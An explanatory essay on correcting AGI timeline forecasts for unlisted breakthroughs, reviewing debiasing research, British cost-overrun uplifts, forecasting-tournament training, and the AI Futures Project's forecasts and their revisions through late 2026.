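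Flyvbjerg describes a case in which reviewers avoided correcting twice for the same optimism. In 2004, the business case for a second tram line in Edinburgh gave a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup reviewed the business case and applied the 57% correction for rail to the base cost, which gave £400 million. Applying it to the £320 million would have given about £502 million.

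A correction factor should generally be applied to the same kind of number it was calculated from. If a forecaster's old lists had no line for unknown steps, the factor should be applied to a new list without one. If the old lists had such a line and were still too short, the factor measures what that line failed to cover, so it should be applied to a new list that includes one.

Corrections to the step count and to the date can overlap in the same way. If a forecaster's past dates were too early by a factor of two, that error already includes the hidden steps and any misjudgement of the pace. Multiplying the step count by 1.9 and then doubling the forecast time would count the hidden steps twice. Davidson found the same danger in his own model. He had chosen a first-year chance as low as 1 in 300 partly because AGI probably needs many separate advances, so lowering the result again for that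 reason would have been a mistake.

Readers can double count too, because a published date doesn't show whether the forecaster has already allowed for hidden steps. Suppose a forecaster starts with six years, doubles it to allow for them and publishes a forecast of 12 years. A reader who has heard that AI researchers are always too optimistic may double it again and expect 24. It's also possible that nobody makes the correction, if the forecaster leaves it to readers and a reader assumes that such a careful forecaster has already made it.

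Forecasters can prevent this by publishing the list of known steps, the allowance for unseen ones and the final date separately. Even then, readers may confuse the numbers. AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers took the default forecast on its website for Daniel Kokotajlo's view, although it used his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. Readers who don't know whose forecast they are reading are unlikely to know which corrections it already includes.

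## Whether corrections work in other fields

Nobody has tested these corrections on counts of missing breakthroughs, because researchers have reached too few of the goals to check whether the counts were right. But researchers have tested similar corrections on students, programmers, transport planners and volunteers who forecast political events. In these trials, giving people figures from other people's projects has generally helped more than telling them to be more careful, which has achieved little.

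### Knowing about the bias

Early trials in other fields suggest that learning that lists of breakthroughs tend to be incomplete may not help a forecaster make a better one. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments on judgments that combine several clues. Almost all the participants were overconfident, even when the researchers had warned them that the tasks were hard.

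*Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city had been negligent in not preparing for a flood. Among people who knew only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought the flood too unlikely to need precautions. Among those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood but was explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. In that group, 56% found the city negligent, so the instructions made no real difference.

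In *Debiasing*, Fischhoff (1982) reviewed attempts to reduce hindsight bias and overconfidence. He proposed four approaches: warning people about a bias, explaining which way it pushes their judgment, giving them feedback, and training them at length with coaching. Someone who reads that forecasters leave out steps and therefore predict dates that are too early has received only the warning and the explanation.

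People may also accept that a bias is common and still think they are an exception. In surveys reported in Pronin, Lin and Ross's *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), people rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average read how this tendency could have affected their answers, but they insisted that their ratings were accurate. Later research found that this blind spot has little to do with intelligence or decision-making skill, so there is no reason to expect AI researchers to be free of it. A forecaster could agree that the field undercounts breakthroughs but see no need to change their own list.

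Training can do better than a warning. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave people a single training session, either a video of about 30 minutes or a computer game of about an hour. Both formats taught people about three biases and how to counter them, and the game added practice and personal feedback. Two experiments covered six biases in all. The games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two or three months later. The videos reduced each by at least 19% both times.

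These are large effects for so little training, but the six biases did not include the planning fallacy or leaving items off a list. The closest was anchoring, or staying too close to the first number one considers, which Tversky and Kahneman used to explain the marble bets. The researchers also measured the biases with test questions, and people can get better at these without making better forecasts.

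One experiment did look for an effect outside the test. Sellier and colleagues (2019) gave 290 graduate students a training game about confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what you already think. Some played it before solving a business case in one of their courses and some afterwards, and nobody told them the two were connected. Those who had already trained were 29% less likely to choose the solution that confirmation bias favours. *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* attributes this to better hypothesis testing in their written answers. The training schedule decided who trained first, so this wasn't a fully randomised trial. Still, it is some evidence that a forecaster could learn to look for reasons why a list of breakthroughs is too short.

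### Breaking the work into parts

Unpacking a task into its parts has worked better than warnings, though the results are mixed. In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans reported experiments on tasks such as holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food. People who first unpacked the task gave longer estimates and underestimated less, and the effect was larger for tasks with more parts. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, suggests that people mispredict partly because they have an incomplete idea of the steps. The undercount in AI forecasts is similar, but forecasters can't list all the steps after a moment's thought, as a shopper can.

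Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly gave online workers one of two surveys, one of which made them unpack a to-do list. The workers given that survey did unpack the list, but this did not significantly reduce the planning fallacy. One null result from an online survey doesn't outweigh several positive experiments, but it suggests that the benefit depends on the task or on how people unpack it.

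Unpacking can even shorten an estimate. In later experiments, time estimates rose when people unpacked unusual parts that take a long time and fell when they unpacked unusual parts that are quick. Similarly, if a forecaster splits "continual learning" into five parts but thinks mainly of three that are nearly solved, the forecast date may move earlier even though the hard parts remain unsolved.

A small finding by Carney (2023) may matter more for breakthroughs. Unpacking lengthened people's time estimates only when their uncertainty came from chance, such as possible interruptions, and not from a lack of knowledge. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate. A forecaster who hasn't thought of a step lacks knowledge, so if this result holds up, unpacking may help least with hidden steps.

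People can also plan in reverse, starting from the finished task and asking what must come just before it. In the four experiments in *Backward planning*, people who did this predicted later completion times than people who planned forwards, and in the last experiment their predictions were also less biased. They seemed to think more about obstacles. Forecasters could easily try this when predicting AGI, although it has the same limit as a premortem.

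### Reviewing past estimates

Forecasters could also try to learn from their own mistakes. Gruschke and Jørgensen had 5 student programmers and 10 professionals repeatedly estimate a task, say how sure they were, do the task and then see how far off they had been. Most were overconfident at first and remained so despite the feedback.

The same two researchers then tested a more thorough review on 20 software professionals in Norway, paid close to their normal fees. All did the same five programming tasks. Half of them, chosen by coin toss, spent at least 30 minutes after each task writing down why their estimate had been right or wrong and what to change. On the four tasks after the first review, the median error was 50% of the actual time in the review group and 49% in the control group. The reviews did not reduce overconfidence either. Both groups became more accurate over time, so without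 the control group the reviews would have seemed to work.

The programmers wrote about 200 words in each review and drew sensible lessons, such as adding time for testing and allowing for unexpected problems. But they hardly changed how sure they were of their estimates. Three times in a row, one programmer gave about a 50% chance that the work would take within 10% of the estimated time. It never did, yet the programmer lowered this figure only slightly, if at all.

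The reviews may even have made people overreact to their latest mistake. From one task to the next, the typical programmer's error changed by 80 percentage points in the review group and by 60 in the control group. This is weak evidence, since each group had ten people, but it is consistent with forecasters setting a correction factor from their latest project alone.

A follow-up had a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 83 other software professionals the record of one of the original 20 and asked how likely that person's next estimates were to be accurate.

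| Chance of being within 10% of the estimate | The programmer's own confidence | An outsider's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth task | 1.8 times the success rate | 0.9 times |
| Fifth task | 2.8 times the success rate | 1.7 times |

The outsiders were much more realistic, although they had the same kind of feedback and had never done the work. They weren't a randomised comparison group, and they were still too confident about the fifth task. Even so, the result suggests that an easy way to improve the personal correction factor is to have a colleague calculate it from the forecaster's old lists and decide how much it should count.

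Hindsight also makes old forecasts hard to learn from. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that when the past seems unsurprising, the future may hold many surprises. Once researchers had invented the attention mechanism, it was easy to think that everyone had known something like it was missing. A forecaster who relies on memory will therefore underestimate how many past steps were hidden and allow for too few new ones. Dated lists written at the time avoid this problem.

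### Uplifts on transport budgets

The closest real-world equivalent to a correction factor is the British optimism-bias uplift. Since 2003 the government has required planners of large public projects to add a percentage to their cost estimates, based on how far similar projects went over budget. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 British transport projects built under this rule with 68 American transport projects from the same period, whose planners used simulations instead of an uplift, and with 50 earlier British projects.

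| Projects | Planned chance of staying within budget | Share that did | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, before the rule | | | 38% |
| Britain, under the rule | 50% | 62% | 5% |
| United States | 70% | 53% | 8% |

The fall from 38% to 5% compares two British groups that are not very alike. The earlier group covered large public projects in general, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns. Park had to use the published average for the earlier group because the government no longer held the records.

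Part of the fall is also arithmetic, because Park's budgets include the uplift. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had found that road projects in several countries cost about 20% more than planned on average. Suppose British planners kept making the same estimates but added the 15% uplift that Flyvbjerg calculated for an even chance of staying within budget. A road first estimated at £100 million would then have a budget of £115 million and cost £120 million, an overrun of about 4%. Park found an overrun of 5% for the British roads. So the larger budgets alone could explain the result, even if the planners' own estimates didn't improve.

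That would still be a success for a forecaster, because an accurate AGI date is just as useful if it came from multiplying a bad estimate by a good correction factor.

The average overruns of 5% and 8% don't show a clear difference between Britain and the United States, because individual projects vary so much. Park gets a statistically significant difference only after raising the British budgets on paper to the level that should give a 70% chance of success, and only with a one-sided test (a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.065). The shares of projects that stayed within budget are better evidence. The American share was 17 points below the planners' target, which is very unlikely to be chance. The British share was 12 points above target, which could easily be luck with 39 projects. The British budgets were therefore better calibrated, though the two countries differ in other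 ways.

The uplift did not make individual projects predictable. One British project finished 58% under budget and another went 176% over, and the spread was wider than in the United States. A correction factor for breakthroughs would probably have the same limitation. It could make forecasts accurate on average across many goals but still leave a large error in the forecast for the particular goal that matters.

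Park also measured overruns only from when engineers had finished the design, and left out cancelled projects. Much of the growth in costs happens earlier, while planners are still working out what to build. AGI forecasts are more like estimates from that early stage, since nobody has a finished design.

Other tests apply the method to completed projects and compare its predictions with what happened. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) did this with real project data in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*. Reference classes predicted both cost and time better than simulations or earned value management, which extrapolates from the progress and spending so far. The result for time is more relevant to AI timelines. But as Park points out, a test on finished projects can't show how planners behave once they know someone will correct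 their estimates. It also leaves out projects that never finished, which would be a serious omission for research goals.

The accuracy of the method depends on finding similar projects. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers about what makes two projects similar. They identified six properties and tested the method on 52 real projects. Even in ordinary project management, defining similarity takes some research. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* updates the British figures with more data from the UK and abroad. An AGI forecaster can't interview anyone who has completed a similar project, and has no newly completed cases with which to update the factor.

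### What planners do with the uplift

Park notes that planners could undo the correction by spending the extra money because it is there, or by making their first estimates more optimistic because they know someone will raise them. Park has no direct data on either, but the results rule out the extreme cases. Half of the British projects finished at least 5% under budget, whereas hardly any would have finished under budget if planners always spent the whole uplift. And if planners had lowered their first estimates enough to cancel the uplift, the old overruns would have continued.

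Milder versions of both are still possible. Suppose a road has a first estimate of £100 million, a budget of £115 million and a final cost of £110 million. It finished 4% under budget, but we can't tell whether it needed the extra £10 million. To find out, researchers would need the first estimates as well as the budgets, and ideally some projects whose planners didn't know there would be an uplift.

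Nobody can use up an allowance in an AGI forecast in this way, unless a laboratory sets its schedule by the forecast and slows down. The more likely problem is that forecasters will lower their first estimate.

Unlike Flyvbjerg, Kahneman thought the method should work even where planners give low figures on purpose, provided an independent agency checks them, as he told Park in 2015. Park thinks the results support Kahneman. Average overruns fell from 47% to 4% on traditionally funded projects, where planners compete for public money and so have a reason to give low figures. They rose from 1% to 9% on privately financed projects, where investors have less reason to do so. But this is weak evidence, because there were only 11 privately financed projects before the rule and 8 under it. If the result holds, it would be useful for AI, because laboratories also have reasons to promise early dates.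 Independent forecasters could then correct those dates without deciding whether the laboratories believe them.

### Training forecasters

The best randomised evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years, when volunteers gave probabilities for 199 political and economic events. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 people to different kinds of training and teamwork. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from reference classes, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors.

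They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. In the first year, untrained people working alone scored 0.44 in the first week of a question, and trained people working alone scored 0.40. In the last week, when there was more news to go on, the untrained group scored 0.31 and the trained group 0.29.

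The project ran for four years. The table shows the later analysis of people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in the year.

| Year | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| Second | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| Third | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| Fourth | 131 | 102 | 7% |

Leaving out people who answered few questions could distort the comparison slightly, because trained forecasters tended to answer fewer in the first year. But the improvement is hard to dismiss because it appeared four years in a row, with new questions each time.

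The improvement is also small compared with the errors that hidden steps can cause. In the earlier example, a forecaster who lists two breakthroughs gives AGI a 50% chance within five years, but allowing for two expected hidden steps lowers the chance to 18%. If 18% is right, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.5, and a perfect correction would reduce it to 0.30. A 10% improvement would reduce it only to 0.45, equivalent to lowering the forecast from 50% to about 46%. The comparison is rough because the 10% is an average over many people and questions, but it suggests that a forecaster who takes a short course should still apply an explicit correction.

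In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used in each explanation. Forecasts that used comparison classes were the most accurate. This is the best sign that the outside view was the useful part of the training, but the forecasters may have chosen to use it on questions with an obvious class of past cases, which are probably easier with any method.

Experience alone did not help much. People who had taken part in an earlier year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, even though they could see their own scores. This fits the results from the Norwegian programmers.

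Teams helped more than training. In the first year, untrained people in teams scored 0.22 in the last week of a question, which was better than the 0.31 for untrained people working alone. Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, so they could notice things one person would have missed. A group that compares lists of missing breakthroughs might benefit in the same way, as long as its members don't all know the same things.

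Training did not protect people from surprises. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and went lower as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained individuals. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have received those scores. One bad result does not mean the forecasts were wrong, but a forecaster who gets a single important question, such as the date of AGI, has no other questions to make up for a bad score.

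There is less evidence about correcting forecasts made by AI systems. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, including two leaders of the tournament project, tried 38 prompts on four language models answering forecasting questions. Most prompts made almost no difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, and telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their forecasts clearly worse. The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so these effect sizes are probably out of date. Still, the small benefit from base rates matches the result for people.

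### Forecasting without regular feedback

People who learn to forecast well usually find out quickly and often whether they were right. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide to better decisions, describes calibration as a skill that people build through feedback and repetition, and gives weather forecasters, bridge players and superforecasters as examples. Questions in the IARPA tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and about a hundred closed each year. If there were one breakthrough every three years, an AGI forecaster would need 300 years to get as much feedback as a tournament forecaster gets in one year.

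Calibration also doesn't carry over well from one subject to another. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters were well calibrated about rain but overconfident on general knowledge questions. An AI researcher could therefore become good at predicting next year's benchmark scores and still be overconfident about how many breakthroughs are still needed.

Reference classes need less from the forecaster because the feedback can come from other people's projects. A British planner who has never built a road can use the uplift. This makes reference classes the most promising of these corrections for AGI, but only if past research goals are similar enough to give a usable factor. We can't tell from the trials whether they are, because the trials' reference classes contained things people had already built many times.

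The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the closest to a direct test of whether general forecasting skill carries over to AI. Its superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics even more than the experts did. Starting from past rates of change helped in the political tournament, but it may have made the superforecasters too slow to expect a sudden improvement.

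## What happened when AI forecasters allowed for unknown steps

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is the best-documented example of AI forecasters allowing time for obstacles they couldn't name. It published each of its estimates separately in April 2025 and has since publicly revised its forecasts, both earlier and later.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when an AI company would have a *superhuman coder*, rather than AGI. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The company would have to be able to run 30 agents for every human research engineer using 5% of its computing power, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The agents would not need to come up with research ideas. Professional forecasters from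 FutureSearch made their own estimates with the same method.

### Adding up the gaps

Eli Lifland gave the most weight to a method called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can score. The forecasters predicted when AI would saturate this benchmark, defining saturation as scoring about as well as the best human could in eight hours. A curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to cross if AI kept improving at its 2024 pace. Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so AI has to cross the gaps in order and the forecasters could add up the months.

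| Gap (median months at the 2024 pace) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a long time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
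| Unknown unknowns | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |
| Unknown unknowns as a share of the sum | 13% | 9% | 20% |

The line for unknown unknowns is an allowance for unknown steps. The sums and shares are only a guide, because when estimates have a long upper tail, as these do, the median of the total is usually higher than the sum of the medians.

Lifland's 5.5-month allowance had an 80% range of 1 to 30 months. He used a lognormal distribution, which makes the average allowance about 13 months. It also leaves a 10% chance that all the unnamed steps together take less than a month, so the allowance doesn't rule out early dates as a flat delay would. The simulation also linked the gaps to each other, so when the listed gaps were large, the allowance was usually large too. This makes sense if large listed gaps are a sign of more hidden steps.

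Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reasoning for their figures. FutureSearch did, but it cited known obstacles, such as memory and the changing wishes of many colleagues. It gave the same reasons, word for word, for the feedback gap, so some of its 14.7 months may count the same difficulty twice.

Some estimates for the named gaps were also rough guesses. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that an AI unable to try many times and keep the best result would need another 1 to 18 months. He thought this was 5% to 50% of the way to tasks that are really hard to check, so he multiplied by 2 to 10, although 5% would mean multiplying by 20. He then cut the result by 50% to 90% for progress already made on the earlier gaps, and got 0.8 to 45 months. A range up to 45 months leaves room for obstacles nobody had thought of, so the last line was not the model's only allowance for them.

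### How much the allowance moved the date

If AI saturated RE-Bench in mid-2026, Lifland's 42.5 months would end in January 2030. His model's median was about a year earlier, December 2028, largely because he expected AI to speed up AI research along the way. The same method gave 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

Their overall forecasts were later, with medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033, because they also adjusted for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's adjustment included a second allowance for unknowns. In an August 2026 AI Futures Project post, he recalled that his instinct had been to push the forecast later because of unknown unknowns. His whole adjustment added more than a year, at least twice the 5.5 months added inside the model.

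The 5.5 months would also take less calendar time, because they are months of progress at the 2024 pace and the unknown gap comes last, when AI would already be doing much of the research. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and he counted algorithms as half of all AI progress. Overall progress would then be 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.5 = 4.75 times as fast, so the 5.5 months would take about five weeks. An allowance measured this way does little to delay the forecast date if the forecaster expects research to speed up a lot.

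The forecasters' other method extended the trend in AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. It had no separate allowance for unknown steps, but Lifland partly allowed for them in the time horizon he required. He thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of about six months on real work, but he raised this to ten years on METR's test tasks, partly because they leave out difficulties such as poor feedback and partly because METR hadn't compared AI with the very best people. This 20-fold increase takes 4.3 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, his central estimate, the increase adds about 19 months to the forecast, far more than the forecasters' explicit allowance for unknown steps.

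### Revisions from May 2025 to August 2026

Lifland's forecasts have moved later and then earlier, but in December 2025 the team also switched to forecasting a somewhat easier milestone, the *automated coder*. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Published | Milestone | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
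|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | 2030 (model: December 2028) | |
| May 2025 | superhuman coder | model only: March 2030 | research gets harder as it goes on |
| December 2025 | automated coder | early 2032 | new model, after errors in the old one |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2030 | time horizons growing faster |
| August 2026 | automated coder | January 2030 | new ways to estimate coding progress |
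| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | AI research speeding up |

The May 2025 changes followed suggestions from Peter Johnson, a critic of the model. They moved the model's median 15 months later but added no gaps to the list. The largest change, which added about eight months, took better account of good ideas becoming harder to find. New assumptions about the growth of research staff and computing power added about six more.

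The model published in December 2025 estimated the date of coding automation from the trend in time horizons rather than from a list of gaps. This removed the line for unknown gaps, so the forecasters had to make any allowance for them afterwards, by judgement.

That month they also reported a programming error in the April model. The model was supposed to gradually increase the multiplier for AI's effect on research speed, for example from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, but the code calculated √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The error made the model's median about nine months too early, which was more than the median allowance for unknown gaps.

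*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened. AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace when they averaged the categories of prediction, and 75% when they averaged the individual predictions. After more data arrived in July, they raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

Slower progress than in the scenario doesn't mean that their forecast was wrong, because Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had described the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, and most of the team had later medians. The grading also can't show whether the April list was complete, because benchmark scores and similar measures track how fast AI is improving but don't measure how much it must improve to become a superhuman coder.

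The forecasts became shorter again in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons. Lifland reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, and Kokotajlo reduced his to 4. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

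Kokotajlo's lower requirement is the clearest revision to the remaining distance rather than the rate of progress. Lowering it from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time. His median moved almost a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so most of the change had other causes.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making engineers twice as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain over normal speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, this gives May 2028. His overall median was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's range was June 2027 to October 2070.

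Lifland wrote that he was glad he had pushed his 2025 forecast from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown unknowns, since the later date now looked more accurate. He pushed his new forecast later too, but by less, because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster on the team, thought the model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and lowered this to 60%.

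They also named two possible obstacles that had not been listed separately in April 2025. Lifland thought a shortage of suitable training data might slow progress. Halstead thought AI's "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether it reasons soundly and does what people want, might become the main obstacle to automating coding. Of everything in the record, these come closest to being unknown steps that forecasters later identified. However, FutureSearch had already mentioned training data in its 2025 reasoning, and neither obstacle has yet turned out to need a breakthrough.

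### METR's estimate of faster progress

The November forecast changed mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and analysing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

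The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The finding therefore provides little evidence about the feedback gap, which Lifland had thought might take up to 45 months to close.

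Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to mean that AI was making progress happen 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about the same figure. In August, under even the team's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

All the forecasters on the team now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is harder to achieve than a superhuman coder because it includes deciding what to research. When the team kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

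If progress was only 1.4 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7, which would have been much less surprising. A result that was very unlikely under the old model is a good reason to doubt the model, but it is also some reason to doubt the measurement, since the measurement depends so much on how one analyses the data.

### What caused the acceleration

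The critics mostly accept that Anthropic is progressing faster, but disagree about how much of the speedup comes from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work for better software alone to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Progress also comes from more training compute, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better software takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two are about equally important, researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. By now it might take ten times, because the easier ideas have run out. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported about twelve times.

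Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that such numbers are implausible. If AI made researchers even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. This follows if working seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people, since large teams are less efficient. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same reasoning, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The survey leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, so AI's total effect should be larger, but 1.3 is still far below twelve.

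Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments is probably about as important as AI's help in explaining the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain it, but did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. One model predicts that doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would produce 1.24 times the usual progress with no extra help from AI. The cause matters for the forecast because AI's help can increase as the models improve, while computing power for experiments depends on how many chips the company can get.

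Even if METR is right about the cause, steps could still be missing. Tadepalli points out that the report is about automating AI research, but many people who forecast later dates expect the delay to come afterwards, when AI has to learn other work that needs data from outside the laboratory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is closer to the AI Futures Project's view, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also thinks that many people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier.

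### Was the larger allowance better?

The larger allowances looked better in August 2026 but worse by November. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a superhuman coder will presumably have arrived by then too, and all three medians from April 2025 will have been too late. In that case Jurkovic, who had the smallest allowance, will have been closest, and FutureSearch, which had the largest, furthest away.

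That still wouldn't show that FutureSearch allowed too much for unknown steps. Its gaps added up to 32 months more than Lifland's, but only nine of those months came from the allowance, and most came from larger estimates for gaps that everyone had listed. Even if FutureSearch was right that the unknown gaps needed 14.7 months of progress at the 2024 pace, its date could still have been too late because AI crossed them much faster.

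Most of the stated reasons for the revisions concerned the rate. The team never reported adding a newly discovered gap to its calculation, but after it stopped using the list, it had nowhere to add one. The lack of additions therefore doesn't show that the original list was nearly complete, and new gaps could keep appearing as AI crosses the old ones.

Nobody can score the forecasts until a superhuman coder arrives, and even then the result will be weak evidence about the allowances. Arrival in either 2027 or 2035 would fall within all three 80% ranges from April 2025. The three forecasts also aren't independent tests of the method, because they used the same benchmark and the same list of gaps. An error in either would have affected all three.

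### Forecasts during a deliberate slowdown

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

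Waiting before using each new model for research would have a larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept this up, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the team's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

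If AI companies slow down much more than this and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the forecasters could blame the slowdown and critics could blame steps missing from the model, and it will be hard to tell who is right. Publishing the expected effect of each delay in advance makes this easier to settle. By the team's own estimates, Anthropic's current measures could explain a miss of several weeks, but not several years.
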